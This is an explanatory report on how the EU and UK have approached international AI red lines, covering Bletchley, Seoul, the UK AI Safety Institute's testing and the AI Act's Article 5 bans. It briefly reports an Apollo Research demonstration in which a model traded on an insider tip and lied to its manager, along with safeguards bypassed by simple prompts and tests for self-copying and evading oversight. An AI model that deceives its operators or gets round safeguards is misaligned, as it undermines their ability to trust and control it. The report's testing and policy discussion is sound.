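# European Union and United Kingdom positions on international AI red lines since the Bletchley Park summit

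## What an AI red line is, and where Brussels and London stood before November 2023

An international red line for artificial intelligence is a limit that states jointly declare no one may cross, however useful crossing it might be. Proposals range from banning governments from scoring citizens by their behaviour to banning AI systems that copy themselves without permission. Several declarations and a few laws already contain such limits, but no treaty sets out a general list.

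The European Union and the United Kingdom have both tried to influence what an international list of AI red lines would contain, but they share a disadvantage. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers in the United States and China build most of the leading models, so European and British rules largely concern systems made elsewhere. The EU banned certain uses of AI at home through its AI Act and promoted that law abroad. It also regulated the most capable models, but set no bans on what they may do. Britain hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and focused on testing models. On 30 November 2026 it called for an international "line in the sand" on human control.

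### Red lines and managed risks

The idea of a red line came to AI policy from older fields. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) lists international humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints (moral rules that hold whatever the consequences). The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a 2025 campaign, apply the term to AI uses or behaviours too dangerous to permit "under any circumstances". Nobody may cross a red line whatever the benefit, whereas a government accepts a managed risk in exchange for a benefit, provided somebody keeps the risk within bounds.

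Software that sorts job applications may discriminate, but a law can require better data and a human check and still let employers use it. When the American and Chinese leaders agreed in 2024 that humans must keep the decision to launch nuclear weapons, they named no safeguards that would make it acceptable to hand that decision to a computer. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) makes the same distinction between harms that better design or oversight can reduce and harms that are inherent in a system's purpose, for which no safeguard is enough.

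A risk threshold, which is easy to mistake for a red line, is a level of capability or risk at which a developer or state says that extra safeguards, or a halt, are required. Under a threshold set by OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, development of a model with a critical level of skill at cyber-attack must stop until the company has specified adequate safeguards. Such a threshold can be strict, but it manages a risk, because work may resume once those safeguards are specified. Most published thresholds are also qualitative, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which leaves room to argue about whether a given model has reached one.

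The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) were divided over red lines, or absolute limits on AI. One former employee of a leading laboratory described a red line as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", meaning that it is crude but visible to everyone. Another thought that lines drawn too early could hold back useful work. A third argued that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it, in this case AI that rapidly improves itself. A ban on one specified kind of self-modification is easy to apply but may miss the dangerous kind. Banning "runaway improvement" would cover the danger, but inspectors would have nothing to measure.

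### Uses, behaviours and legal force

An AI red line is either a use ban, which prohibits people from applying AI to a given purpose, or a behaviour limit, which prohibits an AI system from doing something or being able to do it. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, illustrates the difference with surveillance. A law on how the police may use AI to analyse video restricts the police, while a rule that an AI assistant must never spy through webcams, even to help with a legitimate request, restricts the assistant.

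Governments usually enforce a use ban after the fact, by punishing whoever broke it. They can also enforce a behaviour limit beforehand, by requiring a developer to show before release that the system will stay within the limit. Supporters of behaviour limits emphasise this difference because a fine is a poor remedy for an irreversible loss of control.

It also makes behaviour limits harder to write. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, proposes first marking out conduct that is clearly acceptable and conduct that is clearly not, then using cases to narrow the grey area between them. This method works well for self-replication, because copying is an identifiable event, but poorly for "power-seeking", because a system that acquires more computing power may be serving a harmless goal that its user chose. Even when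 a limit is well defined, the essay concedes that developers of today's large language models probably cannot prove that their systems will respect it.

So far legislators have mostly chosen to ban particular uses of AI. Schwab and colleagues examined rules, guidance, strategies and draft laws in twenty jurisdictions, including the EU and Britain, and found 127 prohibitions relevant to general-purpose AI. Ninety concerned a use, 24 a capability and 13 a harmful outcome. The count excludes defence and national security, so it does not cover weapons, but the imbalance is large. The international debate, by contrast, focuses mostly on capabilities.

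Prohibitions with similar content can differ in legal force, as those on social scoring do. Social scoring means rating people on their conduct or character and treating them worse because of the rating. In 2021 the member states of UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of AI that rejects the practice. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) traces that text partly to a 2019 appeal by Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief. The Recommendation is a political declaration, so no court can penalise a government that ignores it. The AI Act also bans social scoring, but it is binding law, enforced with fines. Britain, as a UNESCO member, had therefore endorsed a red line on social scoring two years before Bletchley without forbidding anything at home.

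### A yardstick for official statements

Ministers and commissioners often use the language of limits loosely. Four questions, drawn up for this comparison and not borrowed from any official test, help to sort what they say:

1. Does the statement name a forbidden act or outcome?
2. Does it forbid that act or outcome regardless of benefit?
3. Does it bind the state that makes it?
4. Can anyone check compliance?

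A red line must name something that is forbidden however large the benefits. Its effectiveness depends on its legal force and on the means of checking compliance.

The first example is the ban on social scoring in the European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, the first draft of the AI Act, from April 2021. It prohibits a specific act, the use of AI by public authorities to rate people's trustworthiness in ways that lead to certain kinds of unfavourable treatment. It has no exception for a scheme that cuts crime or saves money, although one branch of the ban depends on whether the treatment is unjustified or disproportionate, which leaves a court some room for judgement. The proposal bound nobody, but an adopted EU regulation applies directly in every member state, to ministries as well as companies, so adoption changes the answer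 to the third question from no to yes.

Checking compliance is the weak spot. The draft gave national authorities power to investigate, demand documents and have systems tested, but an authority still has to learn that a scoring scheme exists. This gap is common among prohibitions, as 56 per cent of those that Schwab and colleagues collected do not specify who would notice a breach. Absolute prohibitions do worse than conditional ones, with 27 of 39 specifying no means of detection.

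A promise to "manage frontier risks responsibly" is not a red line, because it names no prohibited act or outcome. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The word "manage" implies that development will continue, so the promise sets no limit that applies regardless of benefit. A minister can make it without changing any law, and an inspector would have no standard for judging a company's conduct. A government could allow the release of a model able to copy itself across the internet and still maintain that it had managed the risk responsibly. Such a promise may still have useful results, including funding for testing.

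### Who can commit the European Union, and who can commit Britain

The third question, whether a statement binds the state that makes it, needs care in the EU's case because several institutions speak in its name. The European Commission, the executive, proposes laws and enforces many of them. The Council of the EU, made up of ministers from the 27 member states, and the directly elected European Parliament then amend and adopt those laws as equals, so a Commission proposal can change before it becomes law. For instance, during the negotiations over the AI Act, a compromise text from the Council of the EU extended the social-scoring ban from public authorities to private companies.

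In EU foreign policy, the heads of state or government, meeting as the European Council, set the direction. The Council of the EU must make most decisions unanimously, so a single government can block a common position. The High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, speaks for the Union on foreign and security policy, and the Commission represents it on most other external matters, such as trade. Parliament can debate and ask questions, but has no vote on the common position.

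For a treaty in an area where the EU makes law, the Commission recommends talks, the Council authorises them, and the Commission normally negotiates. The Council then decides whether to sign and conclude the treaty. The European Parliament must consent if the treaty covers a field in which it shares lawmaking power, as it does over the rules in the AI Act. If a treaty also covers powers that the member states have kept, each of them usually has to ratify it too. National security is one of those powers, so France or Poland can take its own position on autonomous weapons at the UN, regardless of what the EU has banned in the civilian market.

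A European Parliament resolution does not commit the EU. In October 2020, Parliament adopted a resolution on AI ethics and attached the full text of a law it wanted. The treaties allow Parliament to request legislation, and the European Commission must give reasons if it declines. In its 2021 proposal, the Commission said it had taken the resolution into account, but it presented a different text. A resolution calling for a global ban on some AI behaviour likewise shows what a majority of members want and puts pressure on the institutions that can act.

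The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation, separate from the European Union, with 46 member states including Britain.

British ministers decide foreign policy, and they can negotiate and sign treaties without a prior vote in Parliament. Before ratifying a treaty, they must ordinarily lay it before Parliament for 21 sitting days, and the House of Commons can delay ratification by voting against it. A prime minister can therefore commit Britain abroad faster than any commissioner can commit the EU. But a treaty does not by itself change domestic law, so a ban that binds British companies still has to pass through Parliament. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, created in February 2023, runs AI policy, while the Foreign Office handles diplomacy and the Ministry of Defence handles weapons. Parliamentary committees and individual members of either House often call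 for tougher rules than ministers want, but these calls are not government policy.

### The proposal of April 2021 and the White Paper of March 2023

The Commission published its draft AI Act on 21 April 2021. Margrethe Vestager, the commissioner in charge of digital policy, said that the EU was "spearheading the development of new global norms", according to data.europa.eu, the EU's data portal. The draft sorted uses of AI into three tiers. Uses with low or minimal risk faced few or no duties. High-risk uses could enter the market if the provider met requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight, and completed an assessment beforehand. The draft prohibited uses with unacceptable risk.

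*Prohibited practices under the draft AI Act*, an analysis by the law firm Taylor Wessing, lists four prohibited practices, with fines of up to €30 million. They were social scoring by the state, manipulation by techniques people cannot consciously perceive, the exploitation of vulnerable groups such as children, and police use of live facial recognition and similar biometric identification in public places. The ban on police use does poorly on the second question of the yardstick because the draft allowed the technology in certain limited cases. Such conditions became typical of EU law, and Schwab and colleagues classify 90 per cent of the Union's prohibitions as conditional. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the list when the Bletchley summit opened.

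Britain had left the EU by then and could set its own policy. In March 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government published a White Paper, a formal policy statement with no legal force. The paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), set out five principles: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a route for people to contest decisions. Existing regulators were to apply them in their own sectors under current law. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, wrote, "Initially, we do not intend to introduce new legislation." Ministers also decided against creating a new AI regulator. They expected to later require regulators to have "due regard" to the principles, but would not do so if the voluntary arrangement worked.

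The UK relied on existing regulators, and the Commission's draft also allowed member states to give enforcement to bodies they already had. Their main disagreement was over categorical rules. The UK government declined to write "blanket new rules" for particular technologies or applications, and gave facial recognition as an example, a field in which the Commission proposed a ban. The government wanted regulators to weigh the risks of using AI against the opportunities missed by not using it. A regulator who must do this in every case cannot rule out any use in advance, so the White Paper does not satisfy the yardstick's first two questions. British law still prohibited much harmful conduct, such as unlawful discrimination, whether or not the offender used AI.

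Neither the Commission nor British ministers had proposed limits on how AI systems could behave. The Commission classified systems by their intended purpose, while the ministers focused on the context in which systems were used. A model that copied itself to another server during a laboratory test, before anyone had assigned it a purpose or put it to use, would not have crossed a red line in either document.

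## Bletchley Park to Seoul: Britain chooses testing over prohibition, November 2023 to May 2024

The Bletchley Park summit made the possible loss of human control over AI a subject of ordinary diplomacy. Britain, as host, wanted governments to study that danger and test models for it, but did not ask them to prohibit anything.

### What governments signed at Bletchley

On the summit's opening day, the UK government published *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). Twenty-eight countries, including the United States, China, India and Brazil, had agreed to it, as had the European Union. Six EU member states (France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain) also signed individually. New Zealand joined in October 2024.

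The signatories worried most about frontier models. They wrote that people might deliberately misuse these models, or that the models might act against human intentions. They singled out cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed more familiar concerns, such as bias and privacy, and welcomed international bodies' existing work on them.

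In response, the governments promised to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop "risk-based policies" at home, while accepting that national approaches might differ. The wording suited both Britain and the EU. It favoured a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach, echoing the title of Britain's White Paper, and allowed countries to sort AI into categories of risk, as the EU's draft law did.

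The declaration prohibits no acts, sets no deadline or level of capability at which a developer must stop, provides no means of checking what the signatories do, and does not mention military AI. A week later, Matt Clifford, the prime minister's representative for the summit, told MPs in *Oral evidence* (2023) to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that the declaration was "not a treaty" and created no formal obligations. He said negotiators had kept it "relatively high-level" while looking for common ground with China.

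That common ground was of some use to anyone who later wanted red lines, since states are unlikely to agree to prohibit an outcome that some of them regard as fantasy. The governments also agreed to nominate experts for a report on the state of the science, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. According to the UK Government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the report would summarise existing research and make no policy recommendations.

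### Sunak's case for testing first

A week before the summit, Rishi Sunak had explained why Britain would not yet legislate in a speech at the Royal Society, *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023). Citing government papers that included an assessment by the intelligence agencies, he also warned that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and that, in extreme and unlikely cases, humanity might lose control of AI altogether. He acknowledged that some experts thought this would never happen, but said the consequences would be so serious that leaders had to act.

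Sunak argued that it was too early to legislate because even developers did not always understand what their models might become capable of. He asked how anyone could write sensible laws for "something we don't yet fully understand". Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that OpenAI had reportedly spent about $60 million on training GPT-4, and that he expected the models due in 2024 to cost between 10 and 100 times as much. Bigger investments produced more capable models, but nobody could predict which capabilities would appear. Sunak also opposed early legislation because his government presumed in favour of innovation as "a point of principle".

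Sunak argued that companies should not be the only ones testing what their models could do. They were competing to build the best models fastest, so relying on their tests meant letting them mark "their own homework". Clifford pointed out that OpenAI had spent six months testing GPT-4 when it had no serious rival, and that it would now feel much more pressure to release early. Companies also lacked the secret knowledge of weapons and cyber-attacks that the most important tests required, so Sunak reasoned that only governments could properly assess risks to national security. He therefore wanted Britain to build the capacity to test models inside government, and to decide on rules once it knew more.

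These premises do not all lead to his conclusion. Not understanding how models work is a good reason to avoid writing detailed technical rules, but a weaker reason to avoid banning an outcome. Parliament could ban the release of models that copy themselves to other computers without understanding how they do it, although inspectors would need a test for it. The worry about companies marking their own homework is an argument for compulsory testing, because a company with commercial reasons to hurry its own tests has the same reasons to turn away a government tester. A short law giving officials a right of access would have solved that problem without deciding what models may do.

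Critics at the time mostly raised other objections. Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"* (2023) records that more than 100 civil society organisations signed an open letter to Sunak. They complained that a closed event dominated by large technology companies was concentrating on speculative risks at the expense of threats "in the here and now", and that it had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI. Emran Mian, a senior official, told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that reporters had "massively oversold" the opposition between the two sets of concerns. The summit had included a demonstration of bias in which a language model giving careers advice recommended diplomacy to an imaginary teenager 93 per cent of the time when the parents were affluent, and 13 per cent of the time when they were less affluent.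 This reply addressed the complaint about the agenda better than the complaint about who had attended.

Greg Clark, the Conservative MP who chaired the committee, objected to the delay. His committee had asked for a "tightly-focussed" AI bill to update existing regulators' powers, but the government's legislative programme of 7 November 2023 did not include one. In Wired-Gov's *Lack of AI-specific legislation in King's Speech risks UK ambitions* (2023), he warned that the EU and the United States were already setting the standards that others would follow, and that by 2025 it might be too late for the British approach to become the international one. ITPro's *Rishi Sunak's stance on AI goes against the demands of businesses* added that many firms wanted clarity and oversight.

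The deepest objection came from a guest at Bletchley, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. In her speech there, *Remarks of President von der Leyen* (2023), she said that complex algorithms "can never be exhaustively tested". If so, more testing could not fully remove the ignorance that Sunak gave as his reason for waiting. Von der Leyen wanted binding rules, and public authorities with powers to intervene when self-regulation failed. She proposed that a European AI Office enforce the rules for the most advanced models in all 27 member states.

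She did not, however, propose banning any behaviour of those models. She compared regulation to motorway guardrails, which keep traffic on the road and let it proceed. The EU and Britain therefore disagreed at Bletchley about whether officials should be able to compel a developer, but neither named anything that a frontier model must never do.

### How the AI Safety Institute tested models

On 2 November 2023 the British government turned a research taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, later renamed the AI Security Institute. The government had already spent or committed £100 million on the taskforce. The institute's job was to find out what advanced models could do and tell decision-makers. In the founding paper, ministers stated that it was "not a regulator".

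The institute could not examine every model. According to its *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (February 2024), it chose models by estimating how likely they were to have harmful capabilities. It considered how much computing power the developer had used in training and how widely available the model would be.

Testing then needed the developer's permission. Its political basis was *Safety Testing* (2023), a statement from the summit's second day in which leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed with companies including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta to collaborate on testing new models before and after release. China had signed the declaration but was not part of this agreement. Clifford told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that there had been no quarrel. He said that the testing would be intrusive, that Britain did not cooperate with China on security,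 and that Chinese and Western AI companies served separate markets. China's absence still meant that the main Western testing scheme did not cover the models of the world's second AI power.

Officials negotiated access company by company. Clifford described the contracts as "hugely complex", because they touched on trade secrets and national security. Britain secured access without logging, so that companies could not train later models on the government's questions. It did not ask for the weights, the numerical values that make up a trained model. Clifford believed testers should have at least as much access as the public would. They could test a chatbot as a chatbot, but they needed the full model if a company planned to publish its weights, which would let anyone alter it.

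Testing began with automated question sets, which gave a rough picture of a model's abilities. Specialists then tried to draw out dangerous help or break the safeguards. Other studies compared what people could do with a model and with ordinary tools such as web search. Some gave the model software tools and a goal to pursue by itself. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published after the Seoul summit, describes how the institute was fitting these methods into short deadlines. Automated tests took a few days. Worrying results led to one or two weeks of manual testing, and a large jump in capability could justify several weeks with outside experts.

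AISI tested whether AI systems could help people carry out chemical, biological or cyber attacks, whether they had harmful effects on society, and whether their safeguards were weak. It also tested for autonomy, including whether a system could copy itself online, deceive people or create AI more capable than itself. In one early study, language models' accuracy on 101 microbiology questions rose from about 5 to 60 per cent between 2021 and 2023. In another project, simple prompts immediately got past a model's safeguards.

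A demonstration by Apollo Research, a partner organisation, came closer to loss of control. Its researchers had a model manage a fictional company's share portfolio and sent it an illegal insider tip. The model bought the shares 70 per cent of the time, and when its manager asked about the tip, it often lied. The institute warned that this single example could not show how often models would behave this way in real use. Still, a government that wanted to forbid AI systems from deceiving their operators would need tests of this kind, which is the best argument for Sunak's preference for testing before prohibition.

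After testing, the institute gave the developer feedback but did not guarantee its accuracy. It kept its methods secret so that nobody could train a model to pass, and published only some results. Governments planned to share findings with other countries where the model would be available, if they could do so securely. Under the founding paper, an evaluation was not a "pass/fail test", and the institute would neither certify a model as safe nor take responsibility for its release. If the institute had found a model that could copy itself across the internet, it could have alerted the company and ministers. The company would still have decided whether to release the model, and ministers had no AI-specific power to stop it.

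The weak point was access to the models, since the companies could, in Clifford's words to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, "renege and walk away from it tomorrow". In February 2024 AISI reported that it had begun testing models before release. In April Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had given such access, and that Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had not yet. In *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024), published that May, the committee wrote that this would undermine the institute's mission if true. It asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access.

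By then the institute had more than 30 technical staff, but the results it announced in its *Fourth progress report* came from models that were already public. Access later improved, and in *Early lessons* AISI reported "several" tests before release. Voluntary access could therefore work, but the companies still decided how much to give. The government after Sunak's welcomed the committee's findings on the need to legislate, according to *Governance of AI*, the law firm Wiggin's summary of the government's reply.

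### Seoul: thresholds for companies and for states

South Korea and Britain co-hosted the next summit on 21 and 22 May 2024. It moved the discussion from finding out what models can do to deciding how much risk is too much.

Sixteen companies signed up to *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024, AGORA database), including the leading American developers, Mistral AI of France and Zhipu.ai of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework had to set thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it. The company would check how close its models were to those thresholds, and explain how it would keep them below and what it would do if one went over. If safeguards could not reduce the risk enough, it promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

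The companies' commitments at Seoul were largely existing British policy. In October 2023, UK Government guidance suggested that developers set thresholds in advance, attach safeguards to each, and be ready to pause if the safeguards were missing. The companies adopted this approach publicly and in shared terms.

Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed the Seoul Declaration, in which they merely "note" the company commitments. The next day, 27 countries and the EU went further in a ministers' statement, which acknowledged that governments had a role in identifying thresholds at which the risks from frontier models would be severe "without appropriate mitigations". Ministers hoped to develop proposals before the French summit. The Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) reproduces the texts. China attended the ministers' meeting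 but did not join the statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024).

The ministers were far more specific than the signatories at Bletchley. They singled out models that could meaningfully help non-state groups develop or use chemical or biological weapons. They also included models that could evade human oversight by getting round safeguards, manipulating and deceiving people, or copying and adapting themselves without explicit human approval. Most later proposals for limits on AI behaviour address much the same risks.

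Computer Weekly's headline, *AI Seoul Summit 27 nations and EU to set red lines*, was therefore understandable but overstated. The ministers described dangerous capabilities without forbidding them. Under their definition, a model that could copy itself would pose a severe risk only if it lacked suitable safeguards. The statement does no better on the yardstick's remaining questions, since "plan" and "ambition" bind nobody and it provides no means of checking compliance.

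### Why a company's threshold is not a prohibition

Suppose a company makes self-copying its threshold, then finds in testing that a new model can copy itself. The company can add monitoring and tighter access controls, judge the remaining risk tolerable, and release the model without breaking the Seoul commitments. If it comes to think the threshold was too strict, it can change its approach as long as it publicly explains why, a requirement that doesn't apply to rivals that never signed.

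If states had instead agreed to prohibit the release of self-copying models, the ban would apply regardless of the company's safeguards. The company could not change the rule, and its rivals in any participating country would face the same one. Regulators or courts would decide whether the company had broken it, at least where governments had written the agreement into domestic law. The company's promise not to develop or deploy a model if its safeguards fail comes closest to a red line, but the company itself judges whether they have failed.

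Company thresholds still have advantages. A developer can adopt one in months, tie it to a particular test and revise it when the evidence changes, whereas a treaty usually takes years and is hard to amend. The promises also produced documents that outsiders could examine. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the policies it compared set conditions for halting development and deployment. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed twelve developers' frameworks and observed that legislators had begun to use such documents as a source. A voluntary threshold may therefore become a legal duty, though not necessarily a ban.

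Britain presented the commitments as a partnership. In a press release, the UK Government said companies would take advice from governments and safety institutes when deciding which risks they would consider unmanageable. AISI had a larger role for the state in mind. In *Early lessons*, it described clearly defined thresholds as part of a "gold standard" for decisions on developing and releasing models, and said it had begun to identify capabilities that should trigger action. That action was meant to reduce the risk and would not necessarily mean stopping.

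The EU signed both Seoul texts, but it did not consider company promises sufficient. Von der Leyen had made that clear at Bletchley when she called public powers a "backstop to self regulation". On 21 May 2024, the day the Seoul summit opened, the Council of the EU gave final approval to the AI Act, which places legal duties on developers of the most capable models. This gave the EU a way to compel developers, which Britain lacked.

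### What became of the shared thresholds

The proposals ministers had hoped for were due before the Paris summit of February 2025, but the summit's declaration set no thresholds. The host had changed the emphasis, and the Montreal AI Ethics Institute noted that speakers talked more about AI's benefits than its risks, which left the aims of the company commitments in doubt. By then, 20 organisations had agreed to those commitments. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, the Commission's president credited the earlier summits with laying the groundwork for safety and said this one was "focused on action".

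Companies and the British institute continued to work on thresholds, but the governments that had promised a shared approach did not produce an agreed list. In September 2025 the Global Call for AI Red Lines was still asking states to agree on limits, and Britain did not call for an international red line until November 2026.

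## The uses the AI Act bans, and how the bans work

The EU began to apply its own bans on AI uses on 2 February 2025, about a week before the Paris summit, while governments were failing to agree on shared thresholds for frontier models. The bans are in Article 5 of the AI Act. The article's original text, available at artificialintelligenceact.eu, prohibits eight practices.

Article 5 restricts what people do with AI and leaves the underlying technology legal. For seven of the banned practices, nobody may place a system on the EU market, supply it for first use there, or use it. For live facial recognition by the police, only the use is illegal, so a company may sell such a system to a European police force. In *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act*, the legal scholar Patricia García Majado could find no clear reason for this difference.

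### What an authority must show

Each ban has several conditions, and an authority has to prove all of them. The ban on manipulation requires the most proof. The system must use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. Their aim or effect must be to seriously impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, leading that person to a decision they would not otherwise have made. The decision must also cause significant harm to somebody, or be reasonably likely to. A chatbot that tricks customers into a slightly more expensive phone contract would probably not meet the harm condition.

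This ban is also the closest Article 5 comes to a behaviour limit. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices established by Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2025) explain that it can apply even if no human intended the manipulation, because a system may learn manipulative techniques from its training data. They make an allowance for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. A model that deceived its developers during testing would fall outside the ban, because the Act does not cover research and testing before a system reaches the market.

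A separate ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, disability, or social or economic situation. The authority must show that a system exploits that vulnerability, that it aims to distort behaviour or has that effect, and that this has caused significant harm or is likely to. It need not prove that the system uses a manipulative technique. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, includes the example of an AI toy that encourages children to attempt dangerous challenges.

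To enforce the ban on social scoring, an authority must show that the rating covers a period of time and leads to worse treatment. It must also show that this treatment either occurs in a setting unrelated to the one the data came from or is unjustified or disproportionate to the behaviour. The final version of the ban also covers companies, but it does not generally apply to credit scoring. The Commission would let an insurer raise the premium of a driver whose car records speeding, if the increase is proportionate. A welfare agency that estimated the risk of fraud from claimants' skin colour would break the law.

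The ban on crime prediction covers systems that assess a person's risk of committing a criminal offence solely from profiling or from personality traits and characteristics.

Three more bans concern faces, voices and other biometric data:

- **Face databases.** Nobody may use AI to build or expand a facial recognition database by indiscriminately collecting images from the internet or CCTV. AlgorithmWatch's *As of February 2025* (2025) names Clearview AI and PimEyes as examples of such systems.
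- **Emotions at work and in education.** An employer or school may not use AI to infer people's emotions from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. A call centre cannot monitor its staff's voices for anger.
- **Sensitive categories.** Nobody may use biometric data to work out an individual's race, politics, religion or philosophy, union membership, sex life or sexual orientation. The exception for policing is badly worded. AlgorithmWatch takes it to exempt law enforcement authorities altogether, whereas the Commission's summary mentions only the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired data sets.

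The ban on face databases comes closest to a red line in the strict sense, because it has no exceptions and authorities do not have to prove that anyone was harmed.

### Live facial recognition by the police

The eighth ban has the most elaborate exceptions. Police may not use live facial recognition, or other real-time biometric identification at a distance, in places open to the public unless it is strictly necessary for one of three purposes:

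- searching for missing people, or for specific victims of abduction, human trafficking or sexual exploitation;
- preventing a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack;
- finding or identifying a suspect in one of the serious crimes listed in an annex, such as murder, rape or drug trafficking, if national law provides for a maximum sentence of at least four years.

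The police can use these exceptions only if their member state has passed a law allowing some or all of them. They must then assess the effect on fundamental rights, register the system in an EU database and get approval for each use from a court or an independent authority. In an emergency, they may start before getting approval if they request it within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete all the data and results. Each search must be limited in area, duration and the people it targets, and no one may make a decision that harms a person's legal position based solely on the system's output.

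The Commission uses the example of a busy festival to show how narrow this exception is. Police may not scan everyone at the entrances to find people on a general list of wanted criminals. They may be able to use the same cameras to look for one drug trafficker who is the subject of a European arrest warrant, if they have reason to expect that person there. After a deadly attack on a Christmas market, they could look for the attacker at nearby railway stations. They could not look for a burglar, even with a good description and a small search area, because burglary is not on the list of crimes.

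However, the ban covers only live identification. If officers search recorded footage afterwards, the Act treats the system as high-risk but does not prohibit it. The Commission gives an example of a permitted use under the Act, in which police use CCTV recordings and social media photographs to identify someone who organised a protest without notifying the city. In a footnote, the Commission questions whether this would be lawful under other rules, since the European Court of Human Rights found facial recognition disproportionate in a similar Russian case.

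Private users also fall outside this ban unless they are acting for the police. A shopping centre breaks Article 5 if it scans for shoplifters on police instructions, but not if it does so on its own account. Data protection law may still prevent private scanning. García Majado recounts that the Spanish data protection agency penalised the supermarket chain Mercadona for using facial recognition to keep out people under restraining orders.

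### What Parliament and the Council gave up

The police exceptions came from a bargain. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for a far stricter list than the four bans in the Commission's draft. It wanted to ban everyone from using live biometric identification in public places, without exceptions. Police could have searched recorded footage only with a judge's permission and only in connection with a serious crime that had already taken place.

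Parliament also wanted to ban the prediction of crimes and minor administrative offences based on profiling or personal traits, including a person's location and past criminal behaviour. It wanted to extend the ban on emotion recognition to policing and border control. The national governments, in the Council, had proposed changes to the Commission's four bans but no new bans.

Parliament and the Council reached a compromise in December 2023, after difficult negotiations over the Act's scope and enforcement, according to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a legal commentary. Parliament gave up its complete ban on live identification and its restrictions on searching recorded footage. It also accepted that police could keep using crime prediction not based solely on profiling or personal traits, and that police and border guards could use emotion recognition.

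The governments accepted four bans that only Parliament had proposed. These covered face databases, biometric sorting by sensitive categories, emotion recognition at work and in education, and crime prediction from profiles alone. Parliament added most of the new categories, while the governments kept most of the police uses within them. García Majado thought it predictable that the ban on crime prediction would become weaker, because several member states already used such tools.

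### One crime-prediction tool in two designs

The ban on predicting crime covers only predictions based "solely" on personal characteristics. Under the Commission's guidelines, it applies when three conditions are met: an AI system is used, it predicts whether individuals will commit a crime, and it relies on nothing except their personal characteristics. Suppose a police force uses an AI system to rate residents' likelihood of committing terrorist offences based only on their age, nationality, address, marital status and type of car. The system would be illegal because it meets all three conditions.

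Suppose the police are investigating a possible armed robbery. They suspect two people, because verified conversations on the dark web show them taking part in groups for buying weapons. An AI system combines crime predictions for different places with number-plate records of the suspects' vehicles, and officers use the results to support their own assessment. This use is lawful, because the officers' assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a crime. The system counts as high-risk, so competent people must supervise it, understand its limits and be able to stop it.

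The ban would still apply to the force's terrorism system if the force added only a token piece of evidence, because the Commission says any other information must be "real, substantial and meaningful". The force could instead rate districts and send patrols accordingly, because that does not assess individuals. If it then used a district's rating in the profiles of the people living there, the ban could apply again.

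In another of the Commission's examples, a judge deciding whether to detain a suspect before trial may lawfully use an AI risk assessment trained on criminal histories, age group, social behaviour, income and employment status. Several of these resemble the characteristics that made the terrorism system illegal, but here prosecutors have already accused the suspect, and the judge makes the decision. Legality therefore depends heavily on the procedure in which a tool is used, and an inspector who examined only the software could not always tell a banned system from a lawful one.

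These examples are persuasive but not binding. Only the Court of Justice of the European Union can give an authoritative interpretation of Article 5.

### Who enforces the bans, and against whom

Breaking Article 5 carries the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or, for a company, 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover if that is more. EU institutions can be fined up to €1.5 million. Each member state decides whether its own public authorities can be fined, which leaves a serious gap in the bans on crime prediction and live facial recognition, which mainly restrict the police.

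National authorities enforce the bans, and member states divide the work differently. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, France's data protection authority covers the crime prediction ban and the four biometric bans, while its audiovisual regulator and consumer protection authority share the two bans on manipulation and exploitation. An Irish bill of February 2026 would make the central bank responsible for financial services and the Workplace Relations Commission responsible for emotion recognition at work. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach can complain. If national authorities disagree about a system used across borders, the Commission can decide whether the bans apply to it.

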